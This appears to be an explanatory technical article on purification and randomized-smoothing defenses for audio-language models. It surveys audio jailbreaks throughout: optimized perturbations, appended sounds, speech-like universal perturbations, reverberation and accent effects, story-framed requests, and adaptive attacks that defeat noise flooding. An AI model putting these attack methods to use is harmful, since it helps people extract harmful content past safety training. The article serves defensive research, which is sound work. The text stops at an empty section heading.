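# Input purification and randomized smoothing as defenses for audio-language models

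## Audio-language models, audio jailbreaks and the place of a purifier

An audio-language model is a language model that takes sound as input, through a component called an audio encoder, and answers in text or speech. People use them to hold spoken conversations, transcribe and translate speech, and ask questions about recordings. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests. An audio jailbreak is an audio input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Some audio jailbreaks keep the words of the request and change only its sound.

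Purification defends against such attacks by changing incoming audio before the model processes it, to remove or disrupt what an attacker has added. The defender can add noise, resample, compress or denoise the audio, or completely resynthesize the voice. Randomized smoothing extends this idea by running the model on many randomly noised copies of one input and combining the results. Neither defense requires retraining the model.

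### From waveform to answer

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that trace the air pressure at the microphone. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Qwen2-Audio, an open model with 8.2 billion parameters that recurs in experiments on defenses, processes a recording. Software first resamples the recording to 16,000 samples per second. It then cuts the waveform into overlapping 25-millisecond windows, one every 10 milliseconds, and measures each window's energy in 128 frequency bands. The result is a mel spectrogram, which shows sound energy over time in bands that roughly follow the spacing of human hearing. The procedure varies little between models. For example, the medical speech model in *Au-M-ol* (2026) uses the same windows with 80 bands.

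The spectrogram goes to the audio encoder, a neural network that turns it into a shorter sequence of vectors. In Qwen2-Audio, each vector covers about 40 milliseconds of sound. A five-second question starts as 80,000 samples, becomes 500 spectrogram columns of 128 numbers each, and leaves the encoder as about 125 vectors. Newer models compress the audio further. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives about 160 milliseconds per vector, which would reduce the same question to about 31 vectors.

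A small connecting network then resizes each vector to the size the language model uses for words, which is 2,048 numbers in the model described in *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025). The language model then handles a slice of sound just as it handles a written word. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats the encoder, connector and language model as the three standard parts of the design.

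Some models also round the encoded audio to entries from a fixed list. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an encoder that replaces each frame, at 25 frames per second, with 20 entries from fixed codebooks. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) uses a neural codec, a learned compressor that encodes audio as discrete codes, to turn each second of sound into 40 tokens from a list of 4,096. These tokens enter the model exactly as text does.

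Qwen2-Audio answers in text. Models that answer in speech usually add a speech generator after the text output. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a model in which one module, the Thinker, writes the answer and a second, the Talker, speaks it. This split allows a safety filter to inspect or replace the text before the Talker speaks it.

A defender can intervene at nearly every stage of this chain. They can change the waveform or the spectrogram before the encoder runs, or act on the written answer at the end. With access to the model's internals, they can also adjust the vectors and activations in between. The developer can intervene earlier, during training. Purifiers work before the encoder, almost always on the waveform.

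### Why sound gives an attacker more to work with than text

An adversarial perturbation is a small signal, found by optimization, that an attacker adds to audio to change the model's output. If x is the recording and δ the perturbation, the model receives x + δ. To find δ, the attacker picks a target output and defines a loss, a number that shrinks as the model's actual output approaches the target. In a model without a rounding step, the whole path from waveform to answer probabilities is differentiable, so the attacker can compute the gradient, which lists how the loss would respond to a slight change in each of the 80,000 samples. The attacker changes every sample a little in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. No single sample has to change much, because the effects of tens of thousands of tiny changes add up.

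Text can't be adjusted in arbitrarily small steps the way audio can. A written request is a sequence of entries from a fixed vocabulary, about 250,000 of them in Qwen3.5-Omni, with nothing in between. Gradients can suggest which word to swap, but the attacker still has to test whole swaps. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) found that the optimization attacks then available for text often failed, even when brute-force search proved that a working input existed. Perturbed images, which are continuous like sound, easily broke the safety training of vision-language models. The paper warned against treating the text result as evidence of safety and conjectured that better text attacks would become as effective. In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) attribute the remaining gap to the difficulty of searching over discrete symbols, which takes a lot of computation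 and may not generalize well.

Discrete audio tokens recover little of the protection of text, because the rounding comes after a continuous calculation. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) explains that the rounded output is constant within each region of the codebook and has no derivative at the boundaries, so an attacker can target the continuous values just before the rounding and push them across a boundary, which changes the token. Luo and colleagues see a trade-off in which continuous representations keep more of the voice but leave more room for attack, while tokenization may discard acoustic cues that a model could have used to recognize danger.

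### What the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the American standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For purification, knowledge matters most. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients through it, as anyone who downloads an open model can. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. This attacker may estimate gradients from many queries, but that is slow and a provider can limit the queries. Alternatively, the attacker may compute a perturbation on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. In Peri and colleagues' experiments, white-box attacks succeeded about 90% of the time and transferred attacks about 10%.

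A black-box attacker can also do without gradients altogether. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) used synthetic voices to speak each harmful request in up to 20 versions that varied in language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speed. They counted the attack as a success if any version worked, and it succeeded for 45.8% of requests across ten open models. Such audio contains no optimized perturbation for a purifier to remove.

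An attacker's knowledge of the defense is separate from their knowledge of the model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows that a purifier is in place and designs the input to still work after purification.

### How small is a small perturbation?

Papers on this subject state loudness as a ratio, in decibels. The signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR) compares the energy of the speech with the energy of the attacker's addition:

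$$\mathrm{SPR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the same calculation with the defender's noise in place of δ. In both, a higher number means a quieter addition. Energy grows with the square of amplitude, so at a ratio of D decibels the addition has 10^(−D/20) times the amplitude of the speech, and each additional 20 decibels reduces its relative amplitude by a factor of ten.

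Peri and colleagues defended speech models by adding noise. Their attacks on one undefended model averaged 64 dB SPR, which is 10^(−3.2), or about 0.00063, of the speech's amplitude. They call this barely perceptible. The loudest defensive noise they tried was 24 dB SNR, about 0.063 of the speech's amplitude and a hundred times the size of those perturbations. When the attacker knew about that noise, the perturbations averaged 10 dB SPR, about 0.32 of the speech's amplitude. That is five times the defensive noise and loud enough for anyone listening to notice.

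Two perturbations with equal SPR can differ considerably in how audible they are, because the ratio uses totals over a whole recording and human hearing is more sensitive at some frequencies than others. Changing the volume does not affect the ratio, because it scales speech and perturbation equally. The same is true when Apertus 1.5 brings every recording to the same peak level before tokenizing it.

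### What a purifier does that other defenses do not

A purifier alters every recording it receives and passes it to the model, whether or not the request is harmful. If it succeeds, it removes the perturbation and preserves the words, leaving a harmful request clear enough for the model to refuse. The refusal still depends on the model's own safety training. Feng and colleagues found that their ten models gave harmful answers to 7.1% of harmful requests read aloud by a synthetic voice with no attack, and cleaner audio would not prevent those answers.

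Unlike a purifier, a guard model examines the input and decides whether to block it. It can therefore stop a plainly spoken harmful request that a purifier would let through, but it can also block harmless requests. In the same study, VoiceShield, a guard classifier built on the speech recognizer Whisper, cut the success rate of directly voiced jailbreak prompts from 17.6% to 0.4%. It lowered the success rate of the attack with 20 spoken versions only from 45.8% to 44.1%, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.1% to 30.7%.

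Answer filtering checks the text of the model's answer rather than the incoming audio. It doesn't require knowledge of how the attacker shaped the sound, which is an advantage over any defense at the input. But in a spoken conversation, the system must either delay the speech while the filter checks the text or play the first words unchecked.

Retraining changes the model's weights so that it refuses more reliably or so that perturbations affect it less. It adds no overhead to later requests, but someone has to own the weights and pay for the training. Other methods fall between these approaches, leaving the weights alone and intervening while the model runs. Feng and colleagues class purification as one of these methods, alongside edits to internal activations and what they call defensive activation. Defensive activation also alters the audio, but it adds a signal designed to trigger the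 model's safety behavior, whereas a purifier only tries to disrupt the attack. Feng and colleagues' experiments compared the guard with a cautionary system prompt and included no purifier, so evidence on purifiers has to come from other studies, often of other kinds of system.

### Three things to measure

Every evaluation of a purifier needs the attack success rate, the model's usefulness on ordinary requests, and the computation that the defense adds.

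The attack success rate is the share of attempts that yield a harmful answer. Feng and colleagues have a judge score the answer to each attack-altered harmful request as 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise, then average the scores. The result depends on which requests are counted and how many tries each one gets. Peri and colleagues drop the questions that a model answered harmfully before any attack, while Feng and colleagues count all 100 of theirs. A single try per request also gives a much lower rate than the best of 20.

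The choice of judge matters at least as much. The simplest judge is string matching, in which a program searches the answer for set phrases. If a purifier adds so much noise that the model misinterprets the request and produces gibberish, a program that searches for phrases of agreement finds none and records a safe answer. The defense then scores well even though it has broken the model. A program that searches for phrases of refusal also finds none, but records a jailbreak. Peri and colleagues avoid both errors by asking a language model to label whether the answer is safe and whether it is relevant to the question. They count a jailbreak only when an answer is both unsafe and relevant. Under this scheme, gibberish is neither a jailbreak nor a proper refusal.

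One of their test models, asked about laundering money, gave advice on lending it, which was safe but irrelevant. For SpeechGPT, an older public model, 61.3% of answers to spoken harmful questions were safe, but only 43.9% were both safe and relevant, so about one answer in six was safe but irrelevant. Noise can cause this kind of confusion, so a falling attack success rate is convincing only if the share of safe and relevant answers does not fall too. Judges also make mistakes. Peri and colleagues tuned theirs, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, against 100 answers they had labeled by hand, and accepted prompts with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) above 80%. With a judge of that accuracy, a gap of one or two percentage points between two defenses means little.

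Researchers measure usefulness in several ways. Feng and colleagues use the share of harmless requests that the system refuses, which averaged 17.1% even without a defense. That share doesn't reflect bad answers, so Peri and colleagues also grade whether responses to ordinary spoken questions are helpful. To test whether the model still recognizes the words, researchers use the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn off the kitchen lights" and the transcript reads "turn of the kitchen light please", two wrong words and one extra over five spoken words make 60%. Chu and colleagues report 1.6% for Qwen2-Audio on the easier test set of LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read English, and 3.6% on the harder one, so a purifier that adds even two points more than doubles the errors on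 clear speech. The rate also depends on the reference transcript. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) compares the transcript of altered audio with the model's own transcript of the clean audio, which measures how much the alteration changed but leaves out any mistakes the model was already making.

Conversation leaves little time for added computation. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives a theoretical delay of 235 milliseconds before the smaller version of that model starts to speak and 435 for the larger. The VoiceShield guard took 136 milliseconds per request on different hardware, more than half of the smaller figure. A defense that runs the whole model many times adds more delay. With eight requests in progress at once, the larger model's delay grows from 435 to 955 milliseconds. Average delays can be misleading when a defense also changes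 what the model answers. In the tests of Feng and colleagues, the guard shortened the time for requests that every model turned down from 2.8 seconds to 2.0, because a blocked request never reached the language model. A purifier blocks nothing, so it adds its processing time to every request.

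## Which jailbreaks a change to the audio can stop

A purifier can stop an attack only if it can damage what carries the attack while leaving the request understandable. Audio jailbreaks differ widely in what carries them. In some, a faint optimized signal runs underneath the speech. In others, the attacker plays an optimized sound before or after the request, changes the voice or accent, or relies on persuasive words. Feng and colleagues sort attacks in a similar way, but they group optimized perturbations with ordinary effects such as reverberation because both alter the waveform. A defender needs to separate the two because an optimized signal may depend on precise values that a small change upsets, while reverberation does not.

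### Faint perturbations under the speech

In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested which frequencies one of these attacks depends on. They optimized a perturbation for each of 520 spoken harmful requests to Qwen2-Audio, changing no sample by more than 1% of full volume. The model gave harmful answers to 0.8% of the clean recordings and 76.7% of the altered ones. The researchers then divided each perturbation into eight frequency bands, deleted one band at a time, and added the other seven to the clean speech. Deleting the highest band reduced the attack's success rate to 5.4%.

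The attack seems to depend more on a complete pattern than on loudness. Turning down the whole perturbation hardly mattered, but deleting a random stretch covering half of the frequency range weakened the attack just as much as deleting the highest frequencies. The tests therefore don't support the idea that the attack depends only on those frequencies, which speech hardly needs. When the eight bands were drawn differently, losing any one of them could sharply reduce success.

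A purifier can't repeat this experiment because it receives the speech and perturbation already mixed, so whatever it deletes from one it also deletes from the other. An attacker who knows which parts of the audio a filter removes may also be able to avoid this fragility by optimizing a perturbation that doesn't use them. In a pilot with 20 requests, Chen and colleagues optimized new perturbations confined to random selections of about half the available times and frequencies, and these succeeded 86% of the time on average.

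Purification is still best suited to this kind of attack. People understand speech over a telephone line or in a noisy kitchen, so a change to the audio can be large enough to scramble a faint pattern without hiding the words. The type of change matters, though. *GRM* (2026) describes an attack that concentrates a small perturbation in selected frequency bands. Smoothing the waveform weakened the attack, but random noise barely reduced its success. Compression also misses some perturbations. According to *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026), lossy codecs discard perturbations added to the waveform but preserve those built in the codec's own internal representation.

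### Sounds before or after the speech

A perturbation that overlaps speech can blur its syllables. Kang, Xu and Li (2024) avoided this in *AdvWave* by leaving the request untouched and appending a short sound. They optimized the sound to trigger a harmful answer and to resemble a car horn, a barking dog or an air conditioner. For SpeechGPT, whose rounding step blocks gradients, they first searched for a sequence of audio tokens that produced the answer, then optimized a waveform that the encoder would turn into those tokens.

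Under attack, SpeechGPT gave answers judged harmful to 60.3% of requests and Qwen2-Audio to 88.4%, compared with 5.3% and 1.5% for the unaltered recordings. The 75.1% success rate on a third model, Llama-Omni, is weaker evidence of the attack's effect because that model had already answered 52.3% of the requests with no attack.

In principle, a purifier could delete an appended sound without changing the spoken request, but it is hard to tell which sounds don't belong. People also ask audio-language models about car horns and barking dogs, and a purifier that removes such sounds makes those questions impossible to answer. An appended sound can also be much louder than a perturbation hidden under speech, so defensive noise that masks the perturbation may leave the appended sound intact. The attacker doesn't have to control the request. *AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports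 attacks that played a sound after another person had finished speaking.

### "I am bad": perturbations that the encoder hears as speech

Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *I am bad*, built universal perturbations, meaning ones that work for many requests instead of one. They attacked SALMONN-7B, an open model with two audio encoders: Whisper, which captures speech, and BEATs, which recognizes types of sound. They started from five recordings lasting 1 to 19 seconds, including a boy asking about the world's highest mountain and the opening of a song. With no text prompt, they adjusted the audio to make the model more likely to produce 66 hateful sentences. They then submitted the finished audio with 140 typed harmful requests that they had not used in the optimization. The model refused all 140 without the attack.

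The attack's success rate reached 65% on requests for hate toward the groups targeted in the 66 sentences. The audio also drew harmful answers in other categories, while the model's accuracy on simple reasoning questions stayed high. To make the attack work across recordings too, the team optimized a one-second snippet to play before four recordings and tested it before the fifth. Across the five choices of held-out recording, it succeeded 28.3% of the time. A snippet optimized on all five recordings and played alone succeeded 40% of the time. Even random noise with no optimization succeeded 8% of the time, which is a concern for defenses that add noise.

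To find out what the model detected in the audio, Gupta and colleagues read Whisper's transcripts at successive stages of the optimization. The transcript of the song changed from its lyrics to the words of a speaker calling himself a bigot, and the BEATs labels came to include speech. Human listeners don't hear these words. Many transcripts were in the first person, and the attack's success tended to jump when the language became nastier. The researchers conclude that the most effective perturbations encode toxic first-person speech, which gives the model a bad character to imitate.

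That explanation covers only part of their data. They also made stealthy versions by limiting how much each sample could change, restricting the change to certain frequencies, or confining it to a prefix as short as a hundredth of a second. The transcripts of these versions stayed ordinary, yet success rates ranged from 7% to 40%, so an attack can work without hidden toxic speech, though such speech may help.

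The team then damaged nine finished jailbreaks in four ways. They silenced short segments, removed frequencies outside a set range with a band-pass filter, ran a denoising program, and re-recorded the audio from a loudspeaker with a phone. The table shows how well the jailbreaks still worked, for all nine together and for four of them.

| Jailbreak | Undamaged | Silent gaps | Band-pass filter | Denoising | Re-recording |
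|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all nine | 30.0% | 22.8% | 31.5% | 20.6% | 12.8% |
| Boy's question, no limit on the perturbation | 33.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% | 31.7% | 16.7% |
| Boy's question, inaudible perturbation | 56.7% | 31.7% | 51.7% | 28.3% | 13.3% |
| Song, no limit on the perturbation | 40.0% | 26.7% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 15.0% |
| One-second universal snippet before the song | 25.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 18.3% |

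Re-recording reduced jailbreak success the most, but a server can't play every request through a loudspeaker. Of the changes that software can make, denoising worked best, and it removed less than a third of the average success. The band-pass filter didn't help. These percentages come from about 60 requests, so a five-point difference is only three requests, and the small increases may be chance. The results may also overstate how well the defenses work, because the researchers had not optimized any of the jailbreaks to survive these changes. Since the harmful requests arrived as text, the experiment didn't test whether a spoken request would have stayed intelligible. The researchers also did not test added noise, codecs, resynthesis or voting.

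### Why resemblance to speech protects a perturbation

A speech purifier has to preserve speech, so it tends to preserve other sounds with the same structure. Hiss spreads evenly over time and frequency, so a denoising program can estimate its level during pauses and subtract it. A voice concentrates its energy in a few frequencies that move together and persist for tens or hundreds of milliseconds. A denoiser is unlikely to remove a perturbation structured like a voice, and a program that rebuilds speech from a compact description may rebuild the perturbation too.

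Developers train speech encoders on large, varied collections of recordings so that the encoders recognize words despite noise and bad microphones. If an attack relies on the encoder recognizing words, this training also helps the attack survive the noise a defender adds.

The experiments in *I am bad* fit this argument loosely. BEATs labeled the altered song as music, static and speech, and denoising cut the song's jailbreak success rate from 40.0% to 11.7%. The altered recording of a boy's question still registered mainly as speech, with a transcript that had become hateful, and denoising reduced its successes by only one request out of 60. Denoising halved the success rate of the inaudible perturbation on the same question. But these are three jailbreaks on one model, and the song and the question differ in more than their resemblance to speech. Also, only the encoder registers the perturbations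 as speech, so a purifier that keeps what human listeners hear as speech might discard them. The study didn't test such a purifier.

### Voice, accent and delivery

Some attacks contain no optimized signal. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, translated 520 harmful English requests into five other languages and had synthetic voices read all six versions to five open models. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 6.23% of the spoken requests and 3.86% of the same requests in writing. The gap was wide in German, at 12.31% for speech and 3.92% for text, but English speech was marginally safer than English text.

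Roh and colleagues also tested accented English. Jailbreaks succeeded 2.54% of the time with voices trained on accented English, such as Kenyan or Australian, and 11.42% of the time with voices trained on another language and made to read English. They suspect artifacts of the speech synthesis, which would mean the accent itself is not the main cause.

Reverberation had a far larger effect than language or accent. One artificial reverberation raised the average rate for English from 2.02% to 17.62% and for German from 12.31% to 41.58%. The highest rate in the study was 61.25%, for Kenyan-accented English in a simulated room. Without reverberation, the rate for the same voice and model was 4%. A classifier labeled the answers safe or unsafe, so some of the increase may come from unsafe answers to misheard requests.

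To stop these attacks, a purifier would have to remove the reverberation or replace the voice. Software can reduce echoes without losing the words, and a system could transcribe the request and read it out in a standard voice. But replacing the voice removes the speaker's tone, emotion and identity, which are among the reasons for giving a language model audio instead of text. A purifier can't undo translation, because it has to preserve the language of the request. Noise is also a poor choice here. In the tests reported in *GRM*, noise and smoothing did not consistently weaken two attacks that edit speech without optimizing a perturbation, and sometimes made them more successful.

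A persuasive tone of voice has little effect when the harmful request is stated bluntly. In *Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a synthetic voice read plainly worded harmful requests in a neutral or an urgent tone. The urgent tone raised the attack success rate from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, two older commercial models. That is about two more successes per 300 requests on GPT-4o Realtime and four more on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

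### The words themselves

The same team then embedded requests from the same set in layered fictional stories. Read in a neutral voice, the stories succeeded 47.3% of the time on GPT-4o Realtime and 88.0% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The best of five persuasive voices raised those rates to 66.7% and 88.3%. Most of the effect came from the story, and picking the best voice after seeing the results exaggerates the voice's contribution. Their highest success rate, 98.3% on Gemini, came from a different procedure that rewrote each request over 30 rounds and carried the best-scoring voice forward.

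The attack also works with human speech. Yu and colleagues had people read 20 of the story prompts aloud, and a plain reading succeeded 45% of the time on GPT-4o and 60% on Gemini. An authoritative reading added two successes on each model. These recordings are acoustically indistinguishable from ordinary requests, so a purifier that preserves the words won't stop the attack.

Across the ten open models tested by Feng and colleagues, jailbreaks that used stories and role-play succeeded 37.6% of the time, about five times as often as plainly spoken harmful requests. Defenses that deal with the meaning of a request can reduce these attacks. A cautionary system prompt cut their success rate to 9.7%, but the models then refused 46.1% of harmless requests, more than two and a half times as many as without the prompt.

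The name AdvWave covers both an attack that optimizes the sound and one that changes only the wording of the request. Kang and colleagues used the second against GPT-4o's speech interface, where they had no gradients. A language model rewrote the request using feedback from a judge, and a synthetic voice read the result. The average success rate was 99.4%. Purification would not have helped, because the audio contained no optimized sound to remove.

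It is less clear whether changing the audio can stop attacks that combine several sounds. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard* describes attacks that use overlapping voices, dialogues, and mixtures of speech with other sounds. Overall, they succeeded 66% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A purifier that isolates the main speaker might separate overlapping voices, but it would do the same to a recording of a real conversation. A guard model that examined the speech, the other sounds and the text together reduced the success rate to 20%.

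### Matching the defense to the attack

A defender can find the attacks they expect in the table and read across each row. "Measured" means the result comes from a test on an audio-language model, and "inferred" means it is a prediction based on how the attack works. Denoising has its own column because several of the tests used it.

| Carrier of the attack | Noise | Compression | Denoising | Resynthesis | Voting over noisy copies |
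|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint optimized perturbation | Should disrupt many (inferred), but barely weakened *GRM* (measured) | Discards perturbations added to the waveform, keeps those built for the codec (measured) | Halved the success of one inaudible perturbation (measured) | Should remove fine detail, less so if it resembles speech (inferred) | Helps if the noise breaks the attack in most copies (inferred) |
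| Optimized sound before or after the speech | Little effect on a loud sound (inferred) | Little effect on a loud sound (inferred) | No reduction for two one-second snippets (measured) | May replace a car horn, may keep a speech-like sound (inferred) | Little effect if the sound survives in most copies (inferred) |
| Voice, accent or delivery | No consistent reduction for edited speech, sometimes an increase (measured) | Little effect (inferred) | Little effect, unless it also removes echo (inferred) | Helps only if it replaces the voice (inferred) | Little effect if the voice works reliably (inferred) |
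| The spoken words | None while the words stay clear (inferred) | None while the words stay clear (inferred) | None (inferred) | None (inferred) | None (inferred) |

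## Adding random noise and choosing its level

The simplest purifier adds random noise to every recording before the model processes it. Researchers call this time-domain noise flooding because it adds the noise to the waveform rather than to the spectrogram computed from it. It takes almost no computation, and the defender only has to choose how loud the noise is. Peri and colleagues introduced the method to audio-language models in *SpeechGuard*, and most of the evidence on how loud the noise should be still comes from their experiments.

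### How to add noise at a chosen level

The defender measures the energy of the recording and draws one random number per sample from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Engineers call such noise white, because it spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies. The defender then multiplies all the random numbers by one factor, chosen to reach the target SNR, adds the result to the recording, and runs the model once. If x is the recording, w the raw noise and D the target in decibels, the model receives

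$$x' = x + c\,w, \qquad c = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{10^{D/10}\,\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

A five-second question of 80,000 samples with a typical (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.1, where 1 is full volume, has an energy of 80,000 × 0.01 = 800. Raw noise with a standard deviation of 1 has an energy of about 80,000. For a target of 30 dB, c is the square root of 800 / (1,000 × 80,000), or about 0.0032, so a typical sample moves by 0.3% of full volume. For 60 dB, c is 0.0001, or about three of the smallest steps in a 16-bit recording.

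Because the formula uses the energy of the whole recording, pauses affect the noise level. Five seconds of silence after the question would make the noise 3 dB quieter at the same nominal setting. A loud sound from an attacker makes the program add more noise over the speech, because the defender can only measure the recording as it arrives and the sound raises the measured energy.

The noise also has to be new for every recording. If a program reused the same noise, an attacker who knew it could optimize the perturbation with that noise included. Similarly, background noise already in a recording gives no protection, because the attacker computed the perturbation with it present.

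### Why the perturbation fails while the words survive

A simple calculation suggests that faint noise should barely weaken an attack. The attacker chooses the small changes to the audio samples so that they all lower the loss, whereas random changes mostly cancel out. If all N samples matter equally, a perturbation is about √N times as effective as random noise of the same size. For 80,000 samples that is a factor of 283, so noise as loud as the perturbation would undo less than 1% of its effect.

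But this calculation assumes that the gradient stays the same after the noise moves the input, and in a deep network it can change sharply over short distances. One likely reason is that encoders such as Qwen2-Audio's work with the logarithm of the energy in each band of the spectrogram, which magnifies small changes wherever the speech is nearly silent. Suppose that the speech puts 1 unit of energy into some high band and the perturbation adds 9. The band rises by 10 dB, a large change to the encoder's input. If the defender's noise puts 50 units there first, the same perturbation raises the total from 51 to 60, a change of only 0.7 dB. In the bands that carry the words, the speech has far more energy than either the perturbation or the noise, so the noise makes little difference.

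The attacks are also fragile because attackers usually stop optimizing as soon as they succeed. Peri and colleagues stopped each attack at the first harmful answer, so the finished recording was barely enough to make the model comply, and a small disturbance can make the model refuse again.

Another of their tests shows how specific each perturbation is to its recording. They took perturbations that had worked on one question and added them to other questions, cutting or repeating them to match the length. Even when they tried ten perturbations on each question, the attack succeeded on only 5.1% to 8.2% of questions. The length adjustment may partly explain the low success rate.

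The model can still recognize the words through the added noise because it has learned from noisy speech. Most of the *SpeechGuard* models were trained on 2,500 hours of recordings that included background noise. A model without such training would have a narrower range of noise levels that disrupt an attack without hiding the request.

### Noise as a detector

Noise flooding began as a way to detect attacks on speech recognition. Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018), in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, worked with a small network that classifies single spoken words, such as "yes" and "no". They reasoned that such networks are less robust to natural noise on adversarial recordings than on ordinary ones, so it should take less noise to change the network's answer to an adversarial recording.

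Their program adds noise in growing amounts until the predicted word changes, and records the amount as a flooding score. It labels a recording as an attack if the score falls below a threshold learned from examples. The researchers calculated five scores per recording, one with noise at all frequencies and four with noise in only a quarter of the range. A classifier that combined the five caught 93.5% of 856 attacked recordings, and 91.8% of its alarms were correct. The score from noise at all frequencies did almost as well alone, catching 93.1% of the attacks with 89.8% of alarms correct.

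About half the test recordings were attacks, so the second figure is higher than it would be where attacks are rare. The results imply false alarms on about 8% of the 900 ordinary recordings. If one recording in a thousand were an attack, a service would see about 85 false alarms for every attack it caught. Rajaratnam and Kalita also warned that they had tested only an unmodified attack and that adaptive attackers had beaten similar combinations of weak defenses on images.

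The detector doesn't transfer easily to an audio-language model. A word classifier chooses from a short list, so a change in its answer is easy to detect, whereas a language model can word the same refusal in many ways. The detector also runs the model repeatedly. Peri and colleagues instead added a fixed amount of noise once and let the model answer, with no detection step. *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022) describes adding noise to the mel spectrogram and then regenerating the waveform.

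### The SpeechGuard results

Peri and colleagues built four audio-language models with the same 300-million-parameter audio encoder. Two used the language model Flan-T5-XL, with 3 billion parameters, and two used Mistral-7B. The researchers left out the speech-recognition stage of training for one Flan-T5 model and gave one Mistral model extra safety training on text. They trained all four on spoken examples to refuse harmful requests.

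The team started with 390 harmful questions in 13 categories and kept the 180 that two leading language models both declined to answer. Fifteen American English speakers read them aloud, and the team used versions at 8,000 and 16,000 samples per second, for a total of 360 recordings. The white-box attack used gradients to push the model toward an answer that opens by agreeing and repeats the question. It ran for up to 100 steps per recording, with no limit on loudness.

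The attackers in the main experiment didn't know about the noise, because the researchers finished each perturbation against the undefended model and only then added noise to the attacked recording. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the four models. The third column compares the energy of the noise with that of the perturbations, which averaged 62 to 68 dB SPR depending on the model. The last column gives the share of ordinary questions that three of the models answered helpfully.

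| Noise level (SNR) | Noise amplitude relative to speech | Noise energy relative to perturbation | Attack success rate | Helpful answers (Flan-T5, Mistral, Mistral with extra safety training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | – | 90.3–93.9% | 42%, 79%, 81% |
| 60 dB | 0.001 | 1.6 to 6.3 times | 2.9–8.1% | 35%, 70%, 73% |
| 48 dB | 0.004 | 25 to 100 times | 0–4.4% | Not tested |
| 30 dB | 0.032 | 1,600 to 6,300 times | 0–2.2% | 30%, 71%, 69% |
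| 24 dB | 0.063 | 6,300 to 25,000 times | 0–2.5% | Not tested |

The quietest noise tested stopped more than nine in ten attacks, although it had only a few times the energy of the perturbation and a thousandth of the amplitude of the speech. Increasing the noise energy about four thousand times, to a signal-to-noise ratio of 24 dB, stopped only a few more.

Differences among the lower rows are too small to rank the settings. Peri and colleagues don't state how many recordings this test used. The rounded percentages fit 146 to 176 per model, about half the collection, with noise added only to recordings on which the attack had already succeeded. Each recording would then change a rate by 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points. This setup might also explain why the undefended rates are lower than the 93.4% to 97.0% the paper reports elsewhere for the same attack.

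Some of the remaining attack successes may come from the noise itself. The team also added noise to recordings with no perturbation, three times at each level, and counted a jailbreak if any of the three answers was harmful. The noise alone jailbroke the models on between 0.3% and 7.3% of the questions they had originally handled safely. For the Mistral model with extra safety training, the jailbreak rate at 60 dB was 5.0%, close to the 5.8% it showed under attack with the same level of defensive noise. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the attacked recordings had only one try each.

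The paper doesn't report how often the defended models gave proper refusals, so misheard questions could account for part of the drop. Noise at 60 dB is unlikely to make speech that hard to recognize, so this is a bigger concern at 24 dB.

### When the attacker knows about the noise

Peri and colleagues ran one adaptive test, against the Flan-T5 model with speech-recognition training and noise at 24 dB. The attacker optimized the perturbations with the defense in place and took steps ten times as large. The attack succeeded 68.2% of the time, compared with 90.9% when the model had no defense and 2.5% when the attacker didn't know about the noise. The perturbations averaged 10 dB SPR instead of 60 dB, which means they had 100,000 times the energy.

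An attacker who knew about the noise therefore regained three quarters of the attack's original success, but had to make the attack louder. The added loudness is a problem for someone who plays a sound near another person's phone and has to avoid attention. It matters less to someone who uploads a recording to get harmful instructions for themselves, because they can make it as loud as they like unless the service checks for strange audio.

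The 68.2% is probably a low estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve. The attack was limited to 100 steps and was still producing new successes late in the run, with about 60% after 50 steps. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) allowed 1,000 steps against undefended Qwen2-Audio and needed 600 to 800 to break 80% of the requests. Step counts aren't exactly comparable across models and step sizes, but 100 is a low limit.

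More computation could also improve each step of the attack. Because the noise is new in every run, a gradient calculated from one noisy copy depends partly on that copy's noise. An attacker can average the gradients from many copies to find a direction that helps on most of them. Peri and colleagues describe a larger step size but no such averaging. An attack that uses more computation might succeed more often, or as often with a quieter perturbation, but their experiment doesn't measure the size of either improvement.

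### The effect on ordinary questions

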